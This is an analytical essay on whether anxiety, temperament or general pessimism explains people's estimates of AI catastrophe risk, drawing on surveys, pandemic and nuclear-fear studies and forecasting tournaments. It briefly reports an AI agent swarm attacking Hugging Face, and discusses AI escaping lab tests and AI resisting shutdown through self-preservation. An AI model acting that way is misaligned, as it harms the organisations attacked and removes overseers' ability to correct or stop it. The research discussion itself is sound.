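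Participants in the study rated how far they agreed with statements such as "I worry that AI will take over the world", but did not estimate a probability, despite the study's title. A neurotic person who thinks a takeover has a 1% chance could agree because she worries about most things, while a calm person who gives it a 20% chance could honestly disagree. Some of the link with neuroticism may therefore come from the wording.

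Many people who work on AI risk belong to the effective altruism movement, whose members try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers. In the 2018 Effective Altruism Survey, men in the movement scored lower on neuroticism than men in the general public. If anxious temperaments explained the concern about AI, one might expect members to be unusually anxious instead. For men aged 21 to 30, the gap was about 0.39 standard deviations, so a random member of that group would score lower than a random man of the same age outside the movement about 61% of the time. The survey measured neuroticism with only two questions.

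Low average neuroticism doesn't rule out an effect of temperament on estimates, because the more neurotic members could still give the higher ones. The survey had no question about the probability of catastrophe, so nobody can check this. Members did say which causes they thought most important, and personality was only weakly associated with their answers.

In 2024, the technology company AE Studio surveyed about 125 alignment researchers and 250 other effective altruists. These effective altruists were more neurotic than those in the 2018 survey, though the two surveys used different questions and may have attracted different kinds of people. AE Studio also measured the alignment researchers' personalities, so its survey came closest of the three to covering the right population. But the company asked them how far they agreed with statements about AI, not how likely they thought a catastrophe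 was. So none of the three surveys measured how a personality trait related to catastrophe estimates.

Newer surveys are larger but have the same gap. *Translation and validation of the artificial intelligence anxiety scale in German* surveyed 3,270 adults in January 2025 and compared their AI anxiety with their symptoms of depression and anxiety. The scale covers fears about how AI will change a person's own life. *Depression and Artificial Intelligence Anxiety Among Chinese University Students* divides AI anxiety into fears of learning to use AI, of losing a job to it, of its misuse and unforeseen effects on society, and of humanlike machines. Someone could have all these fears and still consider extinction impossible.

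Clearer Thinking, a website that publishes psychological research, asked people about 16 concerns about AI. People who had one concern tended to have the others, with an average correlation of 0.48. This pattern could come from a general tendency to worry, or from a belief that AI will soon be very powerful, which would make job losses, misuse and loss of control all more pressing. A survey that asks only about AI can't distinguish between these explanations.

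Researchers sometimes have data on neuroticism but use it for another purpose. PsyPost's *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* describes a study that controlled for neuroticism to check that it didn't explain how beliefs about the end of the world affected people's responses to global threats.

What people have read may affect their estimates as much as their temperament does. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that the AI experts least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophic risk. They may be less concerned because they haven't read the arguments, or a lack of concern may have kept them from reading about the subject. Temperament could also affect estimates indirectly, if anxious researchers read more about AI failures than their colleagues do.

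### People who say what came first

In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* describes how the attack affected someone who works for an AI safety organisation. The writer had previously put p(doom) at 5% to 15%, without giving a date, and had privately mocked the idea that an AI would break out of a laboratory test. After the attack, the writer came to see a serious loss of control as the default outcome unless society responds, and felt scared.

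This order fits the fourth explanation, in which an event causes both the higher estimate and the distress. It also fits the second, since the writer may have concluded that the danger was real before becoming afraid. The first explanation fits less well, because the writer doesn't describe a low mood before the attack.

The same account supports the view that denial lowers estimates. The writer says the old figure came from "emotional vibes" and from wanting an emotionally tolerable position, and calls the earlier doubts a "protective emotional buffer". Giving up those doubts brought some calm along with the fear, because the writer no longer had to reconcile an argument for worry with a gut feeling that nothing so extreme could happen. A questionnaire that recorded only overall mood might therefore have shown little change.

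An earlier episode shows that fear doesn't always lead to a lasting high estimate. In 2022, the writer read an essay by Yudkowsky on why AI would probably kill everyone, which was frightening and seemed intellectually convincing. The danger still didn't feel real, and over the following years the writer grew more sceptical of extreme scenarios.

Another effective altruist has described how several friends reacted to the prospect of powerful AI arriving soon. One had a couple of months of low mood and depression after AI progressed faster than expected, so the news came before the distress. Another, who expects powerful AI very soon and thinks catastrophe likely, keeps calm by telling herself "we will win". A third had known the arguments for some time but only felt their force after talking to someone in a similar family situation who was upset. That conversation could have changed the friend's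 mood without adding any evidence about AI.

One reader replied that he had a lot of anxiety when he was younger but had since stopped worrying. He still lectures on global catastrophes and considers the risk to his young son unacceptably high. If his view of the risk had rested mainly on anxiety, it would probably have faded when the anxiety did. But he gave no estimate from either period, so his estimate may have fallen without his noticing.

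These accounts show that either order is possible, but not how common each is. People who write about their feelings on a forum are unusual, and they are reconstructing the order from memory. Bengio's account of his change of mind has the same weakness. People also tend to look for a cause that makes sense of a feeling, and they remember a famous incident more easily than a month of bad sleep.

### An evening at Harvard

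Surveying people before and after an event avoids relying on their memory of their earlier views. In March 2026, about 180 people attended a public event at Harvard about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nate Soares summarised the book's argument for about 13 minutes, discussed it for 35 minutes with the Harvard physicist Greg Kestin, who raised counterarguments, and then took questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compared the answers of the 89 people who completed a survey both before and after the event.

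The survey adapted AI Impacts' undated question about extinction or permanent disempowerment. Respondents were told to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, so their estimates are conditional and probably higher than unconditional ones would have been. They chose from seven ranges, and Kestin and Soares calculated averages from the midpoints.

The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 29 moved up, 6 moved down and 54 stayed in the same range. Those who had heard a little about the subject moved up by 12 points on average, and those who had heard a great deal moved up by 3. None of the ten self-described experts moved up, and two moved down. People also became more confident in their answers.

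The survey had no question about fear, anxiety or any other feeling, so it can't show whether the event frightened people, or whether those it frightened changed their estimates more. Stable temperament can't explain the change, because temperament doesn't change in an hour, though it may affect who responds to a frightening talk. Good arguments, fear and a wish to agree with the speaker could each explain the change. The study also had no comparison group, such as people who heard a talk on another subject.

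The size of the change doesn't help settle the direction of causation either, because an irrelevant sad story can evidently produce a shift of similar size. The hour of argument changed estimates by about 0.26 in log-odds, while the sad newspaper story in the experiment described earlier raised estimates of unrelated risks by about 0.34.

If Kestin and Soares had also asked about mood, and had contacted everyone again a month later, they could have learned more. Estimates that rose because of fear should drift back as the fear fades, whereas those that rose because of a good argument should last longer. (Some people might stick to a frightened answer simply because they had already given it.)

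Before the Harvard event, audience members who knew more about AI risk did not give significantly higher estimates than those who knew less. But the audience probably included few people who had barely heard of the subject and weren't worried about it, since they would have had little reason to attend. This makes the link between familiarity and concern harder to judge.

### How repeated measurement helps

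Researchers can learn more by asking the same people about their mood and their estimates several times. Suppose one respondent usually puts the chance of extinction by 2100 at 10% and her distress at 4 out of 10. In March, her marriage ends and her distress rises to 7, while her estimate stays at 10%. By June, her distress is back to 4, but her estimate is 13%. If many people's estimates rise after their distress does, distress probably raises estimates. If distress tends to rise after estimates do, higher estimates probably cause distress.

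A common method for such data is the cross-lagged panel model. In a version that compares each person with her own usual level, D is how far her distress is above its usual level and E is how far her estimate is above its usual level, preferably in log-odds:

E(June) = r × E(March) + a × D(March)

D(June) = s × D(March) + b × E(March)

r and s measure how long a departure from her usual level lasts, and a and b are the two effects in the loop described earlier, now over three months. The equations leave out the model's random variation. If distress raises estimates but estimates don't affect distress, a should be positive and b zero.

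Studies should compare each person's distress and estimates with that person's own usual levels. One researcher might have a distress score of 8 and an estimate of 30% in every survey, while her colleague always has 3 and 5%. Her high distress in March then predicts her high estimate in June, although neither has changed. *A longitudinal analysis of conspiracy beliefs and Covid-19 health responses* explains that the traditional cross-lagged model mixes such lasting differences between people with changes within a person. A newer version gives each person a separate baseline, which removes the influence of any constant temperament.

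The results can also depend on how researchers measure perceived risk. *Relationship between perceived risk and compliance with infection control measures* applied the newer model to four surveys of 2,190 Norwegians during the first year of the pandemic and tested all 15 ways of combining its questions about perceived risk. A study of AI researchers would need a similar check, because one respondent may be thinking of extinction by 2035 and another of disempowerment at any time.

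### Worry and perceived risk during the pandemic

People who saw a greater risk from COVID-19 also tended to have more negative emotions. *The relationship between risk perceptions and negative emotions in the COVID-19* combined 58 studies and found a correlation of 0.211, which means the two share about 4% of their variance. The correlation was strongest for anxiety and weakest for depression. All four explanations could produce such a correlation.

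The pandemic gives good evidence that events change how much risk people perceive. *Shared fate was associated with sustained cooperation during the COVID-19 pandemic* followed people from March to August 2020 and found that they saw a higher risk of infection when COVID-19 was more common than usual where they lived. Fixed temperament can't explain this, because the study compared each person with herself. In the Norwegian study, average perceived risk fell by more than a standard deviation between the first two surveys, which also suggests that something changed for everyone at once.

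At any one time, however, people differed widely in how worried they were. *Using Ecological Momentary Assessment to Study the Development of COVID-19 Worries* measured Swedish adults' worry repeatedly on a scale from 0 to 10. The variance was 5.38 between people and 0.77 within a person, so about 87% of the total variation was between people. This is consistent with temperament strongly influencing worry, but lasting circumstances could have the same effect. For example, a person with a lung disease had good reason to worry more than a healthy person throughout the study.

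*Associations between COVID-19 Risk Perceptions and Mental Health, Wellbeing, and Risk Behaviours* (Dyer, Sallis and colleagues, 2022) comes closest to testing the role of temperament. It used a long-running study of families in south-west England that had recorded participants' mental health between 3 and 17 years before the pandemic survey, so COVID-19 can't have caused the anxiety recorded then.

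People who had been anxious before the pandemic had 1.64 times the odds of scoring above the median for perceived COVID-19 risk in mid-2020. But the score combined five questions about worry with three about people's judgments of how likely they were to catch the virus, how severe it would be and what impact it would have. Earlier anxiety predicted more worry about COVID-19, but it did not clearly predict higher answers to the three judgment questions.

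A catastrophe estimate is more like an answer to those three questions than a report of worry. If AI researchers resemble these families, an anxious temperament would make a researcher worry more about a 10% risk without raising the estimate. That would also weaken the case for treating Guingrich and Graziano's result as evidence about probabilities.

The result was different for anxiety during the pandemic. The table shows how many times higher the odds of each problem were among people with above-median scores, after Dyer and colleagues adjusted for factors including earlier anxiety and depression.

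| Problem in mid-2020 | High thought-based score | High worry score |
|---|---|---|
| Probable anxiety disorder | 1.50 | 2.70 |
| Likely depression | 1.12 (not statistically clear) | 1.77 |
| Low wellbeing | 1.18 (not statistically clear) | 1.83 |

People who judged the danger to be greater were therefore more likely to be anxious at the time, even though earlier anxiety hadn't clearly predicted their judgments. That counts against temperament as the main reason for the link between thoughts and anxiety. The other three explanations remain possible: current anxiety could have made people judge the danger to be greater, their judgments could have made them anxious, or an event such as an outbreak at work could have done both.

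Dyer and colleagues also used genetic data, because worry can't change the genes a person is born with. People with genes linked to depression saw slightly more risk, and people with genes linked to wellbeing saw slightly less, but again not on the thought-based questions. A genetic score for anxiety showed no clear link to perceived risk, perhaps because it was a weak measure. Dyer and colleagues interpret these results cautiously because genes can also affect perceived risk in other ways, such as through a person's health or work.

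*COVID-19 Anxiety and Wellbeing at Work in Finland during 2020–2022* surveyed workers five times and found that their anxiety about COVID-19 rose when their general distress rose. Both changes appeared in the same survey, so the result doesn't show which came first. The two measures also overlap, because someone who is anxious about a virus is already somewhat distressed.

### Fear of nuclear war

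Nuclear war resembles an AI catastrophe more closely than COVID-19 does, because people had to judge a disaster that hadn't happened. In the 1980s, researchers found that fear of nuclear war was common among adolescents, especially girls. Several studies linked this fear to psychological distress, but one researcher argued that worrying about nuclear war went with good mental health. Most of these studies questioned young people only once.

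*Fear of nuclear war increases the risk of common mental disorders* (Poikolainen, Aalto-Setälä and colleagues, 2004) reports on a survey of Finnish high-school students in the weeks before the Gulf War of January 1991 and again in 1995. The researchers believed theirs was the first such study to follow people over time. They excluded anyone who had already used mental health services by 1991 and analysed the other 626.

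| Fear of nuclear war in 1990–91 | Share with a probable common mental disorder in 1995 |
|---|---|
| Never in the past four weeks | 24% |
| Less than once a week | 32% |
| Once a week or more | 42% |

After adjusting for trait anxiety and an immature coping style, Poikolainen and colleagues found that the most fearful group had about twice the fearless group's odds of a disorder. The paper's title implies that fear caused the disorders, but the researchers leave open whether fear of nuclear war harms mental health or is an early sign that a person is vulnerable.

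Trait anxiety was a stronger predictor than fear. Even after adjustment, the most anxious students had about 4.5 times the odds of a disorder compared with the least anxious. Questionnaires measure temperament imperfectly, so some of the apparent effect of fear could still be due to temperament. Some students may also have been afraid in 1990 because they already had an untreated disorder, and excluding people who had sought help wouldn't remove those students.

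The students also reported how often they felt afraid, not how likely they thought a war was. A student could fear nuclear war every day and still give it a 2% chance. The study is therefore better evidence about the effects of fear than about the effects of believing that war is likely.

*Nuclear Anxiety Amid the Russian-Ukrainian War 2022 (RUW-22)* notes that public concern about nuclear war rose when Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 and peaked three days later, when Vladimir Putin put Russia's nuclear forces on high alert. Among its Czech student participants, those who feared nuclear war more had more symptoms of depression and anxiety. Hajek, Kretzler and König (2022), in *Fear of war and mental health in Germany*, found a similar link among 3,091 adults three weeks into the war. The invasion can explain why fear rose across the population within days,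 but not why some people became more afraid than others. Both studies questioned people only once, so depression could have come before or after the fear.

### Where repeated measurement fails

Some studies follow people over time but don't measure both perceived risk and distress at each point. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Risk perception of COVID-19, depressive symptoms and Internet addiction among undergraduates*, asked Chinese students about COVID-19 risk in December 2022 and about depression in June 2023. A student who was already depressed in December could have seen more risk because of it, and still been depressed in June. Her answers would make it look as if perceived risk had led to depression.

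Even a study that measures both distress and estimates in every survey can get the direction wrong if an event affects feelings faster than estimates. Suppose an AI incident frightens a researcher on Monday, and she spends the next month reading the technical reports before raising her estimate from 10% to 15%. Surveys at the start and end of the month would record fear first and a higher estimate later. The increase would look like an effect of her fear, although the reports may have justified all of it. Comparing her answers with her own usual levels doesn't solve this, because the incident happened during the study.

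Surveys six months apart also can't show whether fear or the estimate rose first if fear raises an estimate within an hour, because both will already be high at the next survey. Like the comparison of analysts' winter and summer forecasts, repeated surveys provide no evidence from people who never change. Round numbers can also hide changes, for example if a researcher keeps saying 10% while her actual view moves from 8% to 13%.

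Distressed people may also drop out of studies. In the English study, people with a higher genetic risk of anxiety or depression were less likely to complete the pandemic questionnaires. A study of AI researchers could lose its most distressed participants when they burn out or leave the field, and so underestimate any effect of distress.

Experiments avoid most of these problems because researchers assign participants to groups at random. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes one that tested whether news about AI causes distress. Among 2,440 US adults, reading that advanced AI could arrive sooner made people slightly more anxious about losing their jobs to automation, but hardly changed when they expected job losses. If their anxiety rose more than their beliefs changed, being reminded of the threat may itself have upset them. The experiment concerned jobs. News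 of an extinction risk could affect people more, or it could affect them less because it is so hard to believe.

A trial of treatment for depression could test whether distress raises estimates. Researchers could offer therapy immediately to a random half of a group of depressed AI researchers and four months later to the rest, and ask everyone for the probability of extinction by 2100 at the start and end of those four months. An AI incident during that time would affect both halves alike. If the treated half lowered their estimates relative to the others, distress had probably been raising them. But if therapy shifted estimates by 0.34 in log-odds, as much as the sad newspaper story did, and individual changes over four months had a standard deviation of 1, the trial would need about 140 people in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting the shift. Recruiting that many would probably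 be hard, since AE Studio managed to survey only about 125 alignment researchers, most of whom were presumably not depressed.

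## What existential-risk forecasts reveal about general pessimism

One way to test for general pessimism without measuring mood is to ask people who worry about AI to estimate the risk of unrelated disasters. If low mood or an anxious temperament raises a researcher's estimates of every risk, as a sad story did for Johnson and Tversky's participants, her estimate of a deadly asteroid strike should be high too.

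Correlated pessimism is the tendency of people who give high probabilities to one disaster to also give high probabilities to unrelated ones. Unlike the evidence from the mood experiments, most of the evidence on correlated pessimism comes from people who have forecast AI risk, but nobody measured those people's moods or personalities.

### Heninger's general factor of doom

Jeffrey Heninger's *Against a General Factor of Doom* (2022) starts from a survey of climate experts. Those who expected severe damage from climate change and had little confidence in efforts to limit it were more opposed than their colleagues to geoengineering (deliberately cooling the planet). Heninger thought they should have been more open to it, since they had less hope in the alternatives. He guessed that each expert first forms an overall sense of how bad things are, then answers every specific question based on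 it. He called this a "general factor of doom" and wondered whether people who work on AI alignment have one too.

His test is to ask people several alarming questions with no obvious connection. For climate, he suggested asking how much the Asian monsoon would weaken with 1°C of warming and how much carbon dioxide the United States will emit in 2040. An expert with a detailed picture of the world could easily give a worrying answer to one and a reassuring answer to the other. If her answers are all worrying or all reassuring, she is probably using the general factor. For AI, he listed nine questions, including how soon human-level AI will arrive, how hard it is to teach an AI a set of values, and how hard it is to enforce rules on AI research. He had a "vague impression" that many people's answers to these are correlated, but said he had no good evidence for it.

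Some answers should go together. A person who thinks humans are bad at saying what they want will expect trouble both in teaching values to an AI and in writing laws for AI companies. Heninger accepted this but noted that people disagree about which answers belong together. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, for example, seems to think that if human-level AI arrives soon, a sudden leap beyond it is less likely. Someone who shares that view but gives the most alarming answer to both questions needs to explain why.

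Heninger also spot-checked three pairs of questions in AI Impacts' 2022 survey, and the answers didn't look correlated. This is only slight evidence against his idea, because the respondents were machine-learning researchers, and he thought their answers were probably not relevant to people who work on AI safety. Each pair also included a question about when human-level AI would arrive, and a pessimistic researcher who looks forward to human-level AI would have no particular reason to give an early date.

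Heninger wrote that the general factor "feels less like an emotional response" than some related biases, because people have detailed arguments for the very good or very bad futures they describe. That is a weak reason to rule out emotion, since according to Valentine, frightened people are especially good at building arguments. But Heninger may be right that someone can lean towards doom out of intellectual habit, without feeling bad.

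He ended by suggesting that someone test whether people who expect catastrophe in one field also expect it in others. A large forecasting tournament had finished collecting data suitable for that test three weeks before he published.

### Asteroids and AI in one tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute reports that 169 people took part in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. They were superforecasters and experts in AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in separate groups of superforecasters and experts. The organisers then merged superforecaster groups with expert groups, and finally showed everyone the other groups' forecasts and arguments. Participants could revise their forecasts at each stage, and the organisers paid them for accuracy and persuasive reasoning.

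The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that participants who were more pessimistic about AI also tended to give higher risks for biological threats and the use of nuclear weapons. A bad day probably had little effect on the final forecasts, because participants had months to reconsider them.

Part of that correlation is reasonable, since AI could help terrorists design a virus. In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (2024), Matt Clancy, a research fellow at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, therefore looked at a question with no such link. He wanted to know whether the benefits of faster science outweigh the danger of engineered pandemics. The answer depended on whether he believed the experts or the superforecasters.

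Participants estimated the probability that a natural cause, such as an asteroid, a solar flare or a supervolcano, would kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period by 2100. The third most concerned about AI gave 0.14%, 14 times the 0.01% given by the least concerned third. If anything, consistent reasoning would make the more concerned group's estimate slightly lower, because someone who expects AI to kill everyone by 2060, for example, should count 40 fewer years in which a natural catastrophe could kill people.

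The two groups' estimates differ by about 2.6 in log-odds. The sad newspaper story in Johnson and Tversky's experiments shifted estimates by about 0.34, so an ordinary low mood is far too weak to explain the difference. A lifelong gloomy outlook might have a larger effect than one story.

### Whether the experts are too pessimistic

Clancy thinks the asteroid figures mean that either the experts are too pessimistic or the superforecasters are too optimistic, and he considers the first more likely. People who are too pessimistic about catastrophe have a reason to study it and so become experts. He sees no similar reason for people who are too optimistic to enter forecasting tournaments and do well in them. Superforecasters also find out when they were too optimistic, while experts on extinction may never learn that they were too pessimistic. These arguments, along with two others about accuracy,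 lead him to give the superforecasters about a 3 in 4 chance of being right.

The asteroid figures don't quite support a conclusion about experts, because they compare people by their concern about AI, not their expertise. Rose Hadshar's summary of the tournament, written with the institute, gives the median superforecaster's answer to the same question as 0.05%. The figure for the most concerned third is nearly three times as high, and the figure for the least concerned third is a fifth as high. If Clancy is right that low estimates are the realistic ones, the typical superforecaster is too pessimistic as well.

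It is also unclear whether 0.14% is too high. Over the 78 years from 2022 to 2100, it implies one such disaster about every 56,000 years, while 0.01% implies one about every 780,000 years. Our species is roughly 300,000 years old, so it should have lived through about five of these disasters at the higher rate and probably none at the lower. Neither rate is absurd, although a modern population that depends on global trade could be more or less vulnerable than scattered hunter-gatherers were. Geologists have at least some record from which to estimate how often such eruptions and impacts happen, so this is one of the few forecasts that could be used to find out which group of AI forecasters has the distorted view.

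Clancy's point about feedback also has a weakness, because practice on tournament questions could teach people to be too optimistic about rare disasters. Most of these questions run for a year or two, and most dramatic events don't happen in that time. Suppose the true chance of some disaster is 1% a year. In 99 years out of 100, a forecaster who always says 0.1% will score slightly better than one who says 1%, and she could build an excellent record before the disaster happens. Participants in the tournament had a similar incentive. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule of predicting no change, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not occur.

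Clancy's explanation of why experts are gloomy does fit another pattern in the results. On each subject in the table, the median specialist in that subject estimated a higher risk than the median superforecaster.

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Specialists in the subject | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered pathogen kills more than 1% of humanity | 4% | 10.25% | 2.6 |
| Natural pathogen kills more than 1% of humanity | 3.62% | 8.14% | 2.2 |
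| AI kills more than 10% of humanity | 2.13% | 12% | 5.6 |
| AI causes extinction, or leaves fewer than 5,000 people | 0.38% | 3% | 7.9 |

People who fear a particular danger, such as pandemics or AI, may go on to study it, but that would reflect a specific worry rather than general pessimism. The table would also look the same if people learned how serious a danger is by studying it.

General pessimism alone can't explain why the gaps between Toby Ord's estimates and the superforecasters' differ so much in size. Ord, a philosopher, published estimates for many risks in his 2020 book *The Precipice*. His 10% for AI is 26 times the superforecasters' figure for extinction, and his 3.3% for engineered pathogens is 330 times theirs. His 0.1% for nuclear war is only about 1.4 times theirs, and his 0.01% for natural disasters is 2.3 times theirs. Ord's estimates cover a broader set of outcomes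 and run to 2120, which should make all of them somewhat higher. Pessimism that raised all his estimates by the same factor could hardly account for more than the small gaps on nuclear war and natural disasters.

### Other reasons for estimates to rise together

People use the probability scale differently, which could make pessimism about one risk correlate with pessimism about another, even among forecasters who agree about the world. Suppose two forecasters think an AI catastrophe is unlikely and an asteroid catastrophe extremely unlikely. The first has never written a probability below 0.1%, so she says 3% and 0.1%. The second is comfortable with much smaller numbers and says 0.3% and 0.001%. The second looks far more optimistic about both risks, but the two may differ only in the numbers they use to express "unlikely" and "extremely unlikely".

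Public estimates of the chance of human extinction vary enormously. *Public Opinion about Existential Risk* describes two surveys in which Greenberg asked for this estimate in identical words. Each had more than 200 respondents. The median was 1% in one survey and 0.00001% in the other, a 100,000-fold difference.

The format of the question also affects estimates. The tournament's organisers surveyed college graduates as well, whose median estimate for extinction by 2100 was 5%. In a follow-up, they gave respondents examples of low-probability events and asked for odds ("1 in X") instead of percentages. The answers fell by a factor of roughly a million. The examples may have contributed as much as the switch to odds. Superforecasters are used to small probabilities, and many AI experts already had an estimate in mind, so both groups should be harder to sway.

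Because everyone in the tournament answered in percentages, the format alone can't explain why some people gave higher numbers than others, but it could have widened the differences. A person who thinks of percentages as numbers from 1 to 99 will give higher estimates for every rare event than a person who doesn't.

Forecasts of rare good events could help distinguish gloom from a habit of avoiding small numbers. A forecaster with this habit should overestimate both the chance of an asteroid strike and the chance that a stranger wins a large lottery prize. A gloomy forecaster should overestimate only the chance of the strike, since sad participants in Wright and Bower's experiment lowered their estimates of good events. The tournament's results don't seem to include this comparison.

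Forecasters may also share a belief about how easily civilisation breaks. The natural-catastrophe question combines two probabilities:

P(more than 10% die) = P(disaster) × P(more than 10% die, given the disaster)

Two people could agree that there is a 1% chance of an enormous volcanic eruption by 2100 but disagree about its effects. One thinks governments would ration and share food, and gives a 1% chance that the eruption would kill more than a tenth of humanity if it happened. The other expects trade to collapse after two failed harvests, and gives 14%. Their answers to the tournament's question would be 0.01% and 0.14%, matching those of the two groups in Clancy's comparison. The second person also has good reason to give higher estimates for nuclear war, pandemics and AI, because each could cause the same collapse in trade.

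The same belief might explain the views of Heninger's climate experts. Someone who thinks the climate is easy to upset will expect severe damage from warming and be wary of deliberately altering the climate. Either gloom or years of studying supply chains could lead a person to see fragility everywhere. Asking forecasters separately about the eruption and the deaths that follow would at least show where they disagree.

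Finally, the selection of participants could have produced the correlation. The organisers reported that about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Members of that movement read many of the same books about extinction, which discuss asteroids and AI together. If one group had learned to take all such risks seriously and the other had learned to expect little change, the pooled answers would be correlated even if AI and asteroid estimates were unrelated within each group. A correlation among the superforecasters alone would be better evidence for a personal outlook, but Clancy doesn't report whether those who worried more about AI also worried more about asteroids.

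About half of the experts dropped out, compared with about a fifth of the superforecasters. The experts who stayed spent months debating existential risk with strangers, so they may not have been typical of their fields in outlook or temperament.

### Who understands the other side

Nobody can score a forecast for 2100 yet, so the organisers used a substitute called reciprocal scoring. Participants gave their own probability and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, earning more if their predictions were close. The idea is that a person has to understand other people's reasons to predict their answers.

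The participants who best predicted others' forecasts gave the lowest estimates of risk. In the figures Clancy cites for extinction from any cause by 2100, the best fifth of superforecasters gave 0.4% and the worst fifth gave 7%. Among experts, the best fifth gave 1.1% and the worst fifth gave 32%. The pattern also held for AI. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, but in Hadshar's summary the five best predictors among them had a median of 0.24%.

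Clancy takes this as a sign that people with low estimates understand the debate better. However, people often assume that others think roughly as they do, and in this tournament that assumption favoured anyone with a low estimate, because about half of the participants were superforecasters and most of them gave very low risks. Suppose one forecaster believes the risk is 0.3% and guesses that superforecasters will say 0.4%, while another believes it is 20% and guesses 5%. The first will score far better even if neither has understood any of the arguments. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that strong proponents of AI risk did overestimate other people's long-range forecasts for AI.

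Superforecasters also had a social advantage in predicting other people's forecasts. Hadshar notes that they beat the experts only at predicting other superforecasters, who belong to a fairly small circle and have discussed forecasts with each other for years. The two groups were about equally good at predicting experts' forecasts. There is some evidence that reciprocal scores, which measure how well people predict others' forecasts, correlate with accuracy on short-range questions, but none that they correlate with accuracy on questions about 2100.

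### Accuracy on the questions that have resolved

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on these questions, which covered the previous three years, and their estimates of the risk of catastrophe by 2100. None of the correlations was statistically significant.

If gloom distorted all of a person's judgments, the most worried participants should have done worse, so the result counts a little against a general distortion. It can't rule one out, because the 38 questions covered matters such as the price of hydrogen and scores on AI tests, which a frightened person has no obvious reason to get wrong. The three years of forecasting also included few surprises that would have favored pessimistic forecasts.

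Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, but both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so. The table shows the average probability each group gave to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (comprehension of long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
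| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Estimates of extinction risk depend partly on how fast people expect AI to progress, which is separate from pessimism. In a survey after the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that AI able to replace human labour would exist by 2070. Among those who answered, the median superforecaster's estimate of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the median expert's rose from 2% to 6%. Superforecasters would therefore probably have given higher risks if they had foreseen how fast AI would improve. But even when both groups made the same assumption, the experts' estimate was six times as high as the superforecasters'.

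The questions about climate technology are a better test of pessimism because they were about good outcomes. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. On both questions, the experts were more optimistic than the superforecasters and less accurate.

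AI and climate specialists both expected more change than superforecasters did, whether or not the change was welcome. These results fit a tendency to expect big developments in one's own subject better than a tendency to expect the worst. Specialists might expect big developments because they hear about breakthroughs first, or because they are enthusiastic about their subject. However, the AI and climate specialists were different people, so the comparison doesn't show that any one person was hopeful about technology and gloomy about extinction.

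Karger and colleagues also found that the strongest proponents of AI risk gave especially extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. They suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their existing views, and did so more freely when embarrassing feedback was further off. Fear or hope would also have more influence without feedback. But people defend their views out of loyalty or pride too, and Karger and colleagues didn't measure any of these motives.

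### Disagreements that need no emotion

Differences in knowledge explain some of the variation in concern about AI. Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts, most of them academics, for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) and found two clusters of belief. Experts in one cluster saw AI as a tool that its users can switch off, while those in the other saw advanced AI as something more like an agent, which would develop its own drives towards self-preservation and control.

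Respondents who knew more about AI safety tended towards the second view. Of those familiar with "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI systems that outperform their supervisors), 15% agreed that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of those less familiar with it. About 63% of respondents had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all seek things like self-preservation.

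Field's data show a weaker link between familiarity and concern than the strong one he describes. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that people overstate catastrophic risks, which accounts for about 5% of the variation. Only about 10% of the people he wrote to replied, and those already interested in safety had more reason to reply.

The survey included an experiment that bears more directly on emotion. Field randomly assigned each respondent one of four short texts. One was a vivid scenario of the near future, which he chose partly for its emotional force, and another was a magazine article about AI that mentioned neither human-level AI nor extinction. Opinions barely changed after any of them, and the vivid text had much the same effect as the magazine article. This suggests that a short, frightening text doesn't easily sway AI experts.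 But only 87 people reached this part of the survey, or about 22 for each text, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* describes a second project by the Forecasting Research Institute, which brought together 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, to find out why they disagreed. Over eight weeks in April and May 2023, they read about and discussed the probability that AI would cause extinction or an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation by 2100. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The final gap is about 5.3 in log-odds, twice as large as the gap in Clancy's asteroid comparison. Even if the two groups' general outlooks differed by as much as the asteroid gap, about half of their disagreement would still be specific to AI.

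Misunderstanding was not the main cause of the disagreement. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31, and each side could summarise the other's arguments well. The two sides also did not disagree mainly about the next few years. Participants looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds about 2100. One of the best was whether tests would show that AI systems could operate on their own and resist being shut down. The institute calculated that the answer would close only about 5% of the gap between the two sides on average.

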